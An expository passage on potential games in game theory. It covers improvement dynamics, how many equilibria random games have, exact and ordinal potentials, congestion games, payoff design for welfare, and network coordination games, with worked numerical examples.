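The steps do end if players ignore gains smaller than some fixed ε. If U starts at U₀ and can never exceed B, the players can take at most (B − U₀)/ε steps, because each step raises U by at least ε. They stop when nobody can gain ε or more, which is an approximate equilibrium with tolerance ε. This argument requires an upper bound on U, but not continuity or compactness. In the last example, U starts at −1 and can't exceed 0, so a threshold of 0.01 allows at most 100 steps. The players stop after four, at (1/8, 1/16), where the largest available gain is about 0.009.

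### Three meanings of "best"

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues describe pure equilibria as the local maxima of the potential, which is correct if two profiles count as neighbours when they differ in one player's strategy. When strategies are numbers, however, "local maximum" usually means a point where the potential is at least as high as at every nearby point, including those where several players have changed their strategies slightly, so a profile can be a local maximum in one sense but not the other.

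Suppose x and y again lie between −1 and 1, and both players receive U = 3xy − x² − y². At (0, 0) they get 0. If Row alone moves to x, they get −x², and if Column alone moves to y, they get −y², so (0, 0) is a strict equilibrium. But if both move to 0.1, they get 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. The optima are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each worth 1. U is concave in x and in y separately but not jointly, so Radner's result that a person-by-person optimum is the best joint choice does not apply.

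Each player's best reply here is 1.5 times the other's number, or as close to that as the range permits. If play starts at (0, 0.1), Row moves to 0.15, Column moves to 0.225, and so on until they reach (1, 1) on the seventh move. If play starts at (0, 0), neither player moves.

A local maximum of the payoff can also fail to be an equilibrium. Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 2, and U = x² + y². At (−1, −1) both players get 2, and any small change, by one player or both, lowers the payoff. But Row alone could raise the payoff to 5 by jumping to 2, so the profile is not an equilibrium. This can't happen in a finite game with mixed strategies, because the expected payoff is linear in each player's own probabilities. If a player could gain by jumping to another strategy, they could also gain by shifting a little probability towards it.

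A profile can fall short of the best even when no one-player change or small joint change improves the payoff. In the High/Low game, if both players start at Low and each switches to High with probability t, the expected payoff is 10t² + 5(1 − t)², which falls at first and returns to 5 only when t reaches 2/3. The table compares four profiles.

| Profile | Best against one-player changes | Best against small joint changes | Best overall |
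|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) with U = 3xy − x² − y² | yes | no | no |
| (−1, −1) with U = x² + y² | no | yes | no |
| (Low, Low) with mixed strategies | yes | yes | no |
| (High, High) with mixed strategies | yes | yes | yes |

### How many equilibria a random game has

Improvement steps can stop at any pure equilibrium, so it matters how many there are. If we again draw U independently for every profile, the earlier count for two players extends to n players with m strategies each. One-player changes lead from a given profile to n(m − 1) others, so the profile is an equilibrium with probability 1/(n(m − 1) + 1). There are mⁿ profiles, so the expected number of pure equilibria is

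mⁿ / (n(m − 1) + 1).

For two players with two strategies each, the expected number of equilibria is 4/3. The profile with the largest payoff is always an equilibrium, and there is a second one when the second-largest payoff is diagonally opposite, which has probability 1/3. For ten players, the formula gives 1,024/11, or about 93, with two strategies each and 59,049/21, or about 2,812, with three. With no ties, only one of these equilibria is the optimum. The expected number rises with the number of players because the number of profiles grows exponentially, while the number of one-player changes to check at each profile grows only linearly.

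Stanford (1999) showed in *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in finite common payoffs games* that, for two players, the probability of having more than any fixed number of pure equilibria tends to 1 as the players get more strategies. Roberts later found the exact distribution in *Pure Nash Equilibria of Coordination Matrix Games*. A random three-by-three table has one pure equilibrium with probability 30%, two with probability 60% and three with probability 10%, so the table above, with two equilibria (3 and 9), is the most common type. Roberts's formula for the variance shows that the number of equilibria is rarely far from its average. With 100 strategies each, the average is about 50 and the standard deviation about 3.5.

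Random games can average several pure equilibria even when the players' payoffs match in only some cells. In *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) considered two-player games in which each cell gives both players the same payoff with probability p and independent payoffs otherwise. When each player has m strategies, the expected number of pure equilibria is p × m²/(2m − 1) + (1 − p). If m is 100 and p is 0.1, that is about 6, compared with 1 when all the payoffs are independent.

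Mimun and colleagues also proved that for any fixed p above zero, players who take turns choosing best replies reach a pure equilibrium with a probability that tends to 1 as m grows, whereas at p = 0 it tends to 0. The proof of termination fails if even one cell gives the players different payoffs, but its conclusion still usually holds in large random games when p is above zero.

### How many steps it takes

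In a random two-player game with fully shared payoffs, the players usually reach an equilibrium almost immediately. Suppose m is large and the players take turns choosing best replies, starting with Row. After Row's first move, the current payoff is the largest of the m numbers in its column. Column compares it with m − 1 new numbers, and the chance that none is better is about 1/2. If Column finds a better one, the current payoff is now the largest of about 2m numbers, and the chance that Row finds nothing better among about m new ones is about 2/3. If Row does find a better one, the chance that Column then finds nothing better is about 3/4, and so on.

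The probability that the players need more than t moves is therefore about 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/(t + 1), or 1/(t + 1)!. For example, they need more than five moves from about one start in 720. Adding the probabilities for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the average number of moves, 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + … = e − 1, or about 1.72. Mimun and colleagues derived the exact distribution for any m and proved that the average tends to e − 1.

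Best replies end quickly even from the least favourable start. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, proved that the longest sequence of best replies in such a game has length about log m / log log m. They also showed that the expected number of sequences of length k is about 2m/k! when k is small compared with the square root of m. If each player has a million strategies, we should expect five or six sequences of nine moves and probably none of eleven.

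With many players, one player's failure to find an improvement no longer ends the process, since everyone else must fail too. Durand and Gaujal (2016), in *Complexity and Optimality of the Best Response Algorithm in Random Potential Games*, found that n players need about 1.78n turns on average. Nobody changes anything during most of those turns, and the players visit an average of only about log n different profiles, plus a constant no larger than 1.78. A thousand players would take nearly 1,800 turns on average but visit fewer than nine profiles. Much as with two players, the current payoff after t turns is the best anyone has looked at, so the next player improves on it with probability only about 1/(t + 1). Durand and Gaujal also proved that no local search method is faster on random potential games, though the worst case takes exponentially longer.

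These averages depend on drawing each profile's payoff independently. In most practical problems, changing one player's strategy changes the payoff only somewhat, so profiles next to one with a high payoff are likely to have high payoffs too, and there may be many more improvement steps before the process ends.

Because the players stop so soon, the equilibrium they reach is, on average, only slightly better than one picked at random. Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024), in *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, ranked the equilibria of large random two-player games from best to worst and calculated which one the players reach from a random start. By their formulas, if each player has 100 strategies, the game has about 50 equilibria, and the one the players reach ranks about 22nd on average, compared with about 25th for a random pick. About 59% of starts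 lead to an equilibrium in the better half.

Even the worst equilibrium usually has a higher payoff than most cells in the table, since its payoff must be the largest in its row and column. Collevecchio and colleagues proved that when each player has m strategies, its rank among all m² cells is unlikely to be much worse than m log m, which for 100 strategies is about 460th out of 10,000. How much the players lose by missing the optimum depends on how the payoffs are distributed. Roberts calculates that if their probability density falls off like 1/x², which makes very large payoffs fairly common, the best cell is worth at least twice as much as the second best in half of all large games.

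## Which games have a potential, and when welfare is one

The proof that improvement steps end uses only the fact that the common payoff U rises whenever a player gains by moving. The players don't have to receive U themselves. In the battle of the sexes, the couple disagree about where to go, but one function tracks both players' incentives. It is 2 if they go to either event together, 1 if each goes alone to their own favourite, and 0 if each goes alone to the other's favourite. Suppose both are at the fight, which Row prefers. If Row leaves for the ballet, Row's payoff and the function both fall from 2 to 0. If both are at the ballet and Row leaves for the fight, Row's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and the function falls from 2 to 1. In both cases, the function changes by the same amount as Row's payoff.

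### Four kinds of potential

Monderer and Shapley (1996) define several kinds of potential, which differ in how closely they track the players' payoffs. In the table, Δu_i is the change in player i's payoff when i deviates, and ΔP is the change in the potential. The last column compares the game with one in which every player receives P.

| Potential | Condition on every deviation by every player i | Equilibria |
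|---|---|---|
| **Exact** | Δu_i = ΔP | The same, pure and mixed |
| **Weighted** | Δu_i = w_i × ΔP, for a fixed w_i > 0 | The same, pure and mixed |
| **Ordinal** | Δu_i > 0 exactly when ΔP > 0 | The same pure equilibria, but mixed ones can differ |
| **Generalized ordinal** | If Δu_i > 0, then ΔP > 0 | Every pure equilibrium with payoff P is one in the game, which may have more |

In all four cases, a profile that maximises P is an equilibrium, since a profitable deviation would raise P above its maximum.

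An exact potential, which we have so far called simply a potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff when that player alone switches actions. Expected payoffs are averages over pure profiles, so this also holds when players randomise. The game therefore has the same mixed equilibria as the game in which every player's payoff is the potential, and the same approximate equilibria at any given tolerance.

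Under profit sharing, the firm's profit is a weighted potential. If one employee receives 10% of the profit and another receives 2%, the weights are 0.1 and 0.02. The weights affect how much each employee gains or loses when profit changes, but not which strategies each prefers. A change that raises profit by 100 is worth 10 to the first employee and 2 to the second.

A game between competing firms can have an ordinal potential. In Yildiz's example, firms choose how much of the same good to produce, and the price depends on their total output. Firm i earns q_i × (price − c), where q_i is its output and c is the cost per unit. The potential is q_1 × … × q_n × (price − c), which is firm i's profit multiplied by the output of each other firm. If all outputs are positive, firm i's profit is multiplied by a positive number that firm i can't change, so a change in its output raises the potential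 exactly when it raises its profit.

An ordinal potential is a poor guide to how good the equilibria are. For the High/Low game, consider a function that is 1 at (High, High), 2 at (Low, Low) and 0 elsewhere. It is an ordinal potential, since it falls whenever one player deviates from either equilibrium, but its maximum is at (Low, Low), the worse equilibrium. It also gives the wrong mixed equilibrium. In the original game, each player is indifferent when the other plays High with probability 1/3. If this function replaced both players' payoffs, that probability would be 2/3.

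With a generalized ordinal potential, P can also rise when the player who moves gains nothing. If every payoff is 0, no deviation is profitable, so every profile is an equilibrium and every function is a generalized ordinal potential.

### Testing for a potential

The test for an exact potential uses two players, i and j, with two strategies each, while everyone else's strategy stays fixed. Player i switches, then j switches, then i switches back, then j switches back. If the game has an exact potential P, the change in the moving player's payoff at each step equals the change in P. Both players end at their original strategies, so the four changes sum to zero. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that a game has an exact potential if the changes sum to zero for every such cycle.

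Every step around matching pennies can gain 2, for a sum of 8, so that game has no exact potential. A game can fail the test even if it has a pure equilibrium, as in an example from UCSB's lecture notes *Congestion and Potential Games*:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Starting from (Top, Left), Row moves down and loses 1, Column moves right and gains 1, Row moves up and gains 3, and Column moves left and gains 1. These changes sum to 4 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential. It has no weighted potential either, because dividing each player's changes by that player's weight gives a sum of 2/w_1 + 2/w_2, which is always positive. But it has an ordinal potential, with values 0 at (Bottom, Left), 1 at (Bottom, Right), 2 at (Top, Right) and 3 at (Top, Left).

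To see why four steps are enough, suppose we choose a starting profile and give it any value of P. We find P at another profile by changing the players' strategies one at a time and adding up the movers' gains. This works only if every route between the two profiles gives the same total. Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, proves by swapping moves that every route does so when the four-step sums are zero. In that case, two consecutive moves by different players add the same amount in either order, so we can rearrange any route to put all of player 1's moves first, then all of player 2's, and so on. Each player's moves then amount to a single change from their first strategy to their last, so every route has the same total. Only the starting value was a free choice, so an exact potential is unique up to a constant.

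For smooth payoffs over numerical strategies, Luckraz compares the test with the equality of mixed partial derivatives, which requires the effect of j's action on i's marginal payoff to equal the effect of i's action on j's.

The finite improvement property is equivalent to having a generalized ordinal potential, at least in finite games. We have already seen that improvement steps must end if some function rises at every one of them. Conversely, suppose that every sequence of improvement steps ends, and let P(s) be the number of steps in the longest sequence that leads to s. If a player can improve by moving from s to s', then adding this step to the longest sequence leading to s gives a sequence of P(s) + 1 steps leading to s', so P(s') is at least P(s) + 1.

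Monderer and Shapley use this game to show that the property doesn't guarantee an ordinal potential:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

From (Top, Left), Row gains by moving down, then Column gains by moving right, then Row gains by moving up. At (Top, Right), Column gets 0 either way, so play stops. The longest sequences of improving moves leading to these four profiles have 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps, and these numbers are a generalized ordinal potential. The game has no ordinal potential, because it would have to rise three times between (Top, Left) and (Top, Right) but also be equal at both, since Column is indifferent between them. If no player is ever indifferent between two of their own strategies, the finite improvement property does guarantee an ordinal potential.

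### A common payoff in disguise

A game has an exact potential P if and only if we can write every player's payoff as

u_i(s) = P(s) + Q_i(s_−i),

where Q_i depends only on the other players' strategies. If P is an exact potential, then any deviation by i changes u_i and P by the same amount. The difference u_i − P therefore doesn't depend on i's strategy, and we can call it Q_i. Conversely, if the payoffs have this form, a deviation by i leaves Q_i unchanged, so u_i and P change by the same amount.

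An exact potential game is therefore a common-payoff game in which each player also receives an extra amount that they can't affect. Margaret Slade published a similar result in 1994. In *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* (1997), Facchini, van Megen, Borm and Tijs described the two parts as a coordination game and a "dummy game", in which no player's choice affects their own payoff.

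The extra amounts can make the common payoff hard to recognise. The UCSB notes start with the common payoffs in the first table below, then add a constant to Row's payoffs in each column and to Column's payoffs in each row. The second table shows the result of adding 2, −3 and 1 to Row's payoffs and 3, −2 and −4 to Column's.

| Common payoff | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x1** | 1 | 2 | 4 |
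| **x2** | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| **x3** | 7 | 8 | 3 |

| After the additions | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x1** | 3, 4 | −1, 5 | 5, 7 |
| **x2** | 7, 3 | 6, 7 | 0, −3 |
| **x3** | 9, 3 | 5, 4 | 4, −1 |

The equilibria are (x2, y2) and (x1, y3) in both tables, but the players no longer agree much about which outcomes are better. For example, Row prefers (x3, y1) to (x1, y3) by 9 to 5, while Column prefers (x1, y3) by 7 to 3.

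With two players, we can test whether a game has this form by subtracting Column's payoff from Row's in every cell. The common part P cancels, leaving Q_1, which depends only on the column, minus Q_2, which depends only on the row. Any two rows of differences must therefore differ by the same amount in every column. In the second table, the rows of differences are (−1, −6, −2), (4, −1, 3) and (6, 1, 5). In every column, the middle row is 5 above the top row and the bottom row is 2 above the middle. If the differences pass this test, we can recover Q_1 and subtract it from Row's payoffs to get P.

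*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) splits the payoffs of any finite game into three parts: a potential part, a "nonstrategic" part, where a player's own choice doesn't affect their payoff, and a "harmonic" part. A game that fails the check has no exact potential because of its harmonic part. Matching pennies is harmonic. At each of its profiles, the winner would lose 2 by switching and the loser would gain 2, so the changes cancel out.

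### When the potential is not welfare

Monderer and Shapley's version of the prisoner's dilemma has an exact potential:

| Profile | Payoffs | Potential | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Only Row defects | 9, 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Only Column defects | 0, 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 0 | 12 |

The potential is highest at mutual defection, the only equilibrium, where welfare is lowest. Welfare is highest at mutual cooperation, where the potential is lowest and either player can gain 3 by defecting.

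Subtracting the potential from Row's payoff shows why. Whatever Row does, the remainder is −3 if Column defects and 6 if Column cooperates. Column's cooperation therefore adds 9 to Row's payoff through this term, which Column has no reason to care about. The potential includes only what a player loses by cooperating, which is 1 if the other player defects and 3 if they cooperate. In general, welfare is nP plus the sum of all the Q_i. A deviation by i changes the other players' Q terms, so welfare and the potential can move in opposite directions.

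Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, shows how to calculate the potential by averaging. For two players, the method takes each player's payoff in a cell, subtracts the averages of that player's payoffs in the same row and column, and adds their overall average. The result is the part of the payoff that depends on the combination of strategies. A game has an exact potential if and only if this part is the same for both players in every cell. The potential is then this shared part plus, for each player, the average payoff of their chosen strategy across the other player's strategies, minus their overall average payoff.

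In this prisoner's dilemma, each player's overall average is 4. Row averages 5 from defecting, 3 from cooperating, and 0.5 when Column defects. At mutual defection, Row's combined part is 1 − 5 − 0.5 + 4 = −0.5, and Column's is the same by symmetry. Each player's individual part is 5 − 4 = 1. Adding both individual parts to the shared combined part gives 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 at each profile where only one player defects and −2.5 at mutual cooperation. Adding 2.5 to every number gives Monderer and Shapley's 4, 3, 3 and 0. For more players, Sandholm makes the same comparison for every group of players, which gives 2ⁿ component games for n players.

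Welfare is an exact potential only if no player's deviation changes the total payoff of the others. For welfare to be an ordinal or generalized ordinal potential, a deviation can change the others' total payoff, but welfare must rise whenever the deviator gains. *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game of this kind, in which players choose resources and want at least a certain share of the other users to be of their own type. Welfare is a potential in the version where players see only the shares, not the numbers behind them.

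If every profitable deviation from any profile raises welfare (the total payoff), the profile with the highest welfare is an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, every improvement step lowers welfare, so *minus* welfare is an ordinal potential and the profile with the lowest welfare is an equilibrium. Luckraz proposes a condition that applies to each profile separately, requiring that the profitable best replies from that profile either all raise welfare or all lower it. He concludes that if the totals are also all different, the profiles with the highest and lowest totals are both equilibria. Changing one of the 9s in the prisoner's dilemma to 9.1 gives a counterexample. The totals are then all different and the condition holds, but mutual cooperation still has the highest total and isn't an equilibrium.

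### Congestion games

Rosenthal's congestion games are the best-known games whose potential differs from welfare. Let c_r(k) be the cost to each user of resource r when k players use it, and let n_r be the number who use it at a given profile. Rosenthal's potential is

Φ = Σ_r [c_r(1) + c_r(2) + … + c_r(n_r)].

Suppose six drivers choose between a main road, which takes 2k minutes if k of them use it, and a back road, which always takes 11 minutes. The potential is (2 + 4 + … + 2k) + 11 × (6 − k). The total driving time is 2k² + 11 × (6 − k), since each of the k drivers on the main road spends 2k minutes there.

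| Drivers on main road | Minutes on main road | Potential | Total driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 52 |
| 3 | 6 | 45 | 51 |
| 4 | 8 | 42 | 54 |
| 5 | 10 | 41 | 61 |
| 6 | 12 | 42 | 72 |

Drivers want to reduce these costs, so any choice of roads that minimizes the potential is an equilibrium. With five drivers on the main road, nobody wants to switch, because a driver on the main road would go from 10 minutes to 11 and the driver on the back road would go from 11 to 12. But the total travel time is lowest with three on the main road. If a fourth driver joins them, that driver saves 3 minutes and the potential falls by 3, but the other three each take 2 minutes longer, so the total rises by 3.

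When a driver switches roads, the old road's sum loses its last term, which is the driver's old cost, and the new road's sum gains a term equal to the driver's new cost. The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's cost does. The same argument applies when players use several resources at once, such as all the roads along a route.

Every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game. Monderer and Shapley proved this, and *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered*, by Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues, later gave an easier proof. The decomposition into P and Q_i suggests how to construct the congestion game. The common part has one resource for each strategy profile, and a player uses that resource whenever they play their part of the profile. If all n players use it, each receives the value of P at that profile; otherwise its users receive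 nothing from it. When the players choose profile s, each therefore receives exactly P(s) from the common part.

The extra amounts come from a separate resource for each player i and each combination t_−i of the other players' strategies. Player i always uses this resource, and each other player uses it unless they play their part of t_−i. It gives Q_i(t_−i) if there is only one user and nothing if there are more. Player i is the only user exactly when the others play t_−i. So when the others play s_−i, player i receives Q_i(s_−i) from these resources, and nobody else receives anything from them.

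Rosenthal's formula requires costs that depend on how many players use a resource but not on who they are. Alimi and colleagues found a potential for some games where the users' types matter. In the bakers and millers game, bakers prefer locations with more millers per baker, and millers prefer locations with more bakers per miller. Suppose location V has five bakers and seven millers, while W has three of each. A baker at W has one miller per baker, and moving to V would raise this to 7/6.

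The potential is the logarithm of the number of combinations of line-ups across the locations, where line-ups at a location differ only in the order of people's trades. V has 792 line-ups and W has 20, which gives 15,840 combinations. After the baker moves, they have 1,716 and 10, which gives 17,160 combinations, or 13/12 times as many. This ratio equals the baker's new payoff plus 1, divided by the old payoff plus 1. The same relationship holds for every move, so the potential rises exactly when the player who moves gains. Alimi and colleagues also use the potential to show that with n players and q types, the number of improvement steps grows no faster than n³ × log q.

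### Designing payoffs so that welfare is the potential

An organiser who can choose what each player receives has simple ways to make welfare the potential. Let W(s) be the value the organiser wants to maximise, such as the total of the players' original payoffs.

One way to make W an exact potential is to give every player the payoff W(s), so that the game has common payoffs. In Monderer and Shapley's prisoner's dilemma, each player would then receive 12 if both cooperate, 9 if only one does, and 2 if neither does, so mutual cooperation would be the only equilibrium.

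Paying everyone the whole total costs n × W(s). The profit-sharing scheme that Groves considered still makes W a weighted potential, and it costs less because the shares can sum to 1 or less. In a large organisation, however, each share may be tiny. If 1,000 employees share the profit equally, someone whose extra work is worth 500 to the firm receives 0.50 for it. Groves points out that his theory, like most economic theory, assumes that people will respond to even a penny.

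The other way is to set each player's payoff equal to their *marginal contribution*, which is W(s) minus what W would be if that player were absent and everyone else kept the same strategy. The player can't affect the subtracted term, so any deviation they make changes their payoff and W by the same amount, and W is again an exact potential.

For the six drivers, W is minus the total driving time. A driver's marginal cost is their own driving time plus the delay they cause others. With k drivers on the main road, each delays the other k − 1 by 2 minutes apiece, so an organiser could charge each of them a toll worth 2(k − 1) minutes. With three drivers on the main road, driving time plus toll is 6 + 4 = 10 minutes each, compared with 11 on the back road. A fourth driver who switched to the main road would face 8 + 6 = 14. With the toll, the optimal split of three drivers on each road is the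 only equilibrium split in this example.

Both ways require the organiser to know enough to calculate the payments. Groves studied a company whose head makes decisions that affect every unit, based partly on the unit managers' reports. Managers paid only on their own unit's profit may gain by sending false reports. He proposed paying each manager their unit's profit plus what the head expects the rest of the company to earn, minus a constant. The head calculates the expected earnings from the reports, assuming that everyone follows the best plan. The managers then have an incentive to report accurately and make the best decisions, and the head doesn't need to check the reports.

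Groves's proof assumes that the conditions facing different units are statistically independent, and shows that if everyone else follows the best plan, each manager's expected pay differs from the company's expected payoff only by a constant. This makes the best plan an equilibrium, though it doesn't make welfare a potential at every profile. Unlike profit sharing, the scheme also protects managers' pay from other managers' bad decisions, but not from their bad reports.

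Using totals or marginal contributions as payoffs ensures that the best profile is stable, but players may still get stuck at an inferior equilibrium such as (Low, Low).

### Nearly common payoffs

Often the players' payoffs are only approximately equal. Suppose that every player's payoff at every profile is within e of some function U, and let s* maximise U. If player i switches to t_i, then

u_i(t_i, s*_−i) ≤ U(t_i, s*_−i) + e ≤ U(s*) + e ≤ u_i(s*) + 2e.

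The first and last steps hold because the payoffs are close, and the middle one holds because s* maximises U. No player can gain more than 2e by deviating, so s* is an approximate equilibrium with tolerance 2e, or a 2e-equilibrium.

We can't improve on 2e in general. In matching pennies, every payoff is within e = 1 of U = 0, so every profile maximises U, and the loser can always gain exactly 2 by switching.

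If the optimum of U is much better than the profiles one deviation away, it can remain an exact equilibrium even when the players' payoffs differ from U. Suppose the players of the High/Low game also make a side bet of k, which Row wins if their choices match and Column wins if they don't. The bet changes each payoff by k. At (High, High), Column receives 10 − k and could get k by switching, so the profile is still an equilibrium if k is at most 5. At (Low, Low), Column receives 5 − k, so that profile is an equilibrium only if k is at most 2.5. For k between 2.5 and 5, only the better equilibrium remains. If k is above 5, no pure equilibrium exists.

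Stability depends on how closely changes in the players' payoffs match changes in a function Φ. If, for every deviation, the change in the deviator's payoff differs from the change in Φ by at most α, then every equilibrium of the common-payoff game with payoff Φ is an approximate equilibrium of the original game with tolerance α. The payoffs themselves can differ greatly from Φ, since each may include a large Q_i.

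*NePPO* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar et al., 2026) uses this idea to train several AI agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment and whose goals partly conflict. Existing methods are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium only in special cases, such as when the agents share a payoff or when two agents have opposite payoffs. NePPO starts with a candidate function Φ and trains the agents as if Φ were everyone's payoff, until they reach a joint policy π. For each agent, it then finds the policy that would maximise that agent's real payoff if the others kept to π. The agent's discrepancy is its gain in real payoff from switching to that policy, minus the resulting change in Φ. NePPO adjusts Φ to reduce the largest discrepancy, then repeats these steps.

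Since π is an equilibrium when everyone receives Φ, no agent can raise Φ by switching. An agent's gain in real payoff from switching therefore can't exceed the largest discrepancy, α, so π is an approximate equilibrium with tolerance α. In experiments, NePPO performed better than two popular training methods, IPPO and MAPPO.

Φ therefore has to match the agents' incentives only around π. Every game with an equilibrium has a Φ with no discrepancy, even if the game has no potential. To construct one, let π be the equilibrium, and let Φ be 1 at π and 0 everywhere else. But writing down this Φ requires already knowing the equilibrium, so in games far from having a potential, finding a good Φ may be as hard as finding an equilibrium.

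## Networks of two-player games with shared payoffs

When players interact only in pairs, and both members of each pair receive the same payoff from their game, the sum of all the pairs' payoffs is a potential.

In a *polymatrix game*, the players are the points of a graph, and each link between two of them represents a two-player game. Each player chooses one strategy, uses it with every neighbour, and receives the sum of the resulting payoffs. Simon and Apt (2012), in *Social Network Games*, define the same class without a graph, by requiring that the effect of one player's choice on another player's payoff never depend on what anyone else does.

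A *network coordination game* is a polymatrix game in which the two players on each link receive the same payoff from it. In *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games*, Cai and Daskalakis suggest such games as models of how ideas and technologies spread through social networks. The shared payoff can also be higher when the two players choose differently, as with two competing firms that both profit from choosing different markets.

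Each link is a small common-payoff game, and we could find its best cell by looking at its payoff table. But a player must play the same action with every neighbour, and the best cells of different links may require that player to choose different actions.

Some common-payoff games cannot be written as a sum of two-player payoffs, one for each link. An example is a game in which three players each get 1 if all three choose High and 0 otherwise.

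### Two ways to pay the players

Let q_ij(s_i, s_j) be the payoff of the link between players i and j, and let U be the sum over all links, with each link counted once:

U(s) = Σ_links q_ij(s_i, s_j).

If every player receives U, the network is a common-payoff game. The usual definition instead gives each player only the payoffs from their own links, as in Panageas and Piliouras (2014), *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*.

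The two ways of assigning payoffs can give players very different amounts, but a player who deviates gains the same under both. When player i switches strategies, only the payoffs on i's own links can change. U therefore changes by the same amount as the sum of those payoffs, so i's gain is the same in both games. The two games therefore have the same equilibria, pure and mixed, and U is an exact potential for both.

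This also follows from the marginal contributions in the last section. If player i were absent, i's links would produce no payoff and the other links would be unaffected. A player who receives only the payoffs from their own links therefore receives exactly their marginal contribution to U.

If each of the n players receives U, the sum of the payoffs on all links, welfare is n × U. If players receive only the payoffs from their own links, welfare is 2 × U, because each link's payoff goes to two players. Cai and Daskalakis prove that half of welfare is an exact potential in this second case. In both cases, a profile that maximises welfare also maximises U, so it is a pure equilibrium.

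When players receive only the payoffs from their own links, an improvement step that raises the mover's payoff by g raises welfare by 2g, because the mover's neighbours together also gain g. Some neighbours may lose if the others gain enough to offset it.

### A triangle

Suppose three players each choose A or B. Players 1 and 2 each receive 3 from their link if they match, players 2 and 3 each receive 2 from theirs if they match, and players 1 and 3 each receive 4 from theirs if they differ. Swapping A and B for every player changes no payoffs, so we need to consider only four of the eight profiles.

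| Choices of 1, 2, 3 | Payoffs of 1, 2, 3 | Potential | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, A, A** | 3, 5, 2 | 5 | 10 |
| **B, A, A** | 4, 2, 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **A, B, A** | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A, A, B** | 7, 3, 4 | 7 | 14 |

If all three start at A, player 3 can gain 2 by switching to B. Player 1 then gets 4 more and player 2 gets 2 less, so the neighbours together also gain 2. The potential rises from 5 to 7 and welfare from 10 to 14. After that, no player can gain by switching.

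Player 1 could instead have moved first, gaining 1 and bringing welfare to 12. Player 2 would then gain 1 by switching to B as well, which leads to (B, B, A). This is the last row of the table with A and B exchanged, so welfare is again 14.

No profile yields a positive payoff on all three links, because if player 1 matches player 2 and player 2 matches player 3, then player 1 also matches player 3. The players do best by giving up the link worth 2, for a total of 3 + 4 = 7.

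The players don't agree that this is best. Player 2 gets the most when everyone matches, and player 3 gets the most when only player 1 differs. If all three received U, they would all prefer the last row, but their incentives to deviate and the equilibria would stay the same.

In this triangle, every sequence of improvement steps ends at an optimum. Sequences in other network coordination games can end at a suboptimal outcome, as in the High/Low game, which is a network with a single link.

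### Private payoffs

People may also care about their own choice regardless of what their neighbours do. Someone choosing a phone provider might want the one their friends use but also have a favourite. Rahn and Schäfer (2015), in *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games*, add a private payoff q_i(s_i) for each player and show that the game still has an exact potential:

P(s) = Σ_i q_i(s_i) + Σ_links q_ij(s_i, s_j).

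Improvement steps therefore still end, so a pure equilibrium still exists. But welfare now includes each private payoff once and each link's payoff twice, so it is no longer a multiple of P.

Suppose a link pays each player 2 if both choose A and nothing otherwise, and player 1 also gets 3 for choosing B. Welfare is highest at (A, A), where each player gets 2 and the total is 4. This optimum is unstable because player 1 can get 3 by switching to B, which leaves player 2 with 0. The switch raises the potential from 2 to 3 but lowers welfare from 4 to 3.

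Suppose a deviation changes the mover's private payoff by a and the mover's total payoff from links by b. The mover then gains a + b, and welfare changes by a + 2b. In the example, a is 3 and b is −2. A profitable deviation can lower welfare only if it raises the mover's private payoff and lowers the mover's total payoff from links.

The two payoff rules now have different optima but still have the same equilibria. If both players in the example received P, each would get 3 when player 1 chooses B and only 2 at (A, A), so (A, A) would no longer be best.

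We can limit the damage if no payoff is negative. Welfare W is then at least P and at most 2P. If s maximises P and s* maximises welfare,

W(s) ≥ P(s) ≥ P(s*) ≥ W(s*)/2.

So at least one equilibrium has at least half the best possible welfare, and this bound can't be improved. If player 1's private payoff for B were 2.01 instead of 3, player 1 would still choose B, and welfare would be 2.01, compared with a best possible welfare of 4.

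### Links that pay the two players differently

If the two players on a link receive different amounts, the network might not have a potential. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Some coordination problems are harder than others*, point out that if each link's game has an exact potential, the sum of these potentials is an exact potential for the network. If each player instead receives a fixed positive multiple of every link's shared payoff, U is a weighted potential. The profile with the highest potential might not have the highest welfare, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

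The two can differ even if everyone wants to match their neighbours. Suppose four players form a square, with links 1–2, 2–4, 4–3 and 3–1. Players 1 and 2 prefer A, while 3 and 4 prefer B. For each neighbour who makes the same choice, a player gets 9 if the player prefers that choice and 1 if not. This is a scaled version of a game Deligkas and colleagues describe.

If everyone chooses A, players 1 and 2 get 18 each, and players 3 and 4 get 2 each, for a total of 40. If everyone chooses their favourite, each gets 9, for a total of 36. Both profiles are equilibria. To compare their potentials, we can start with everyone at A, switch players 3 and 4 to B one at a time, and add up each one's gain from switching. Player 3 loses 2 and player 4 then gains 8, so the potential is 6 higher when everyone chooses their favourite, though the total payoff is 4 lower.

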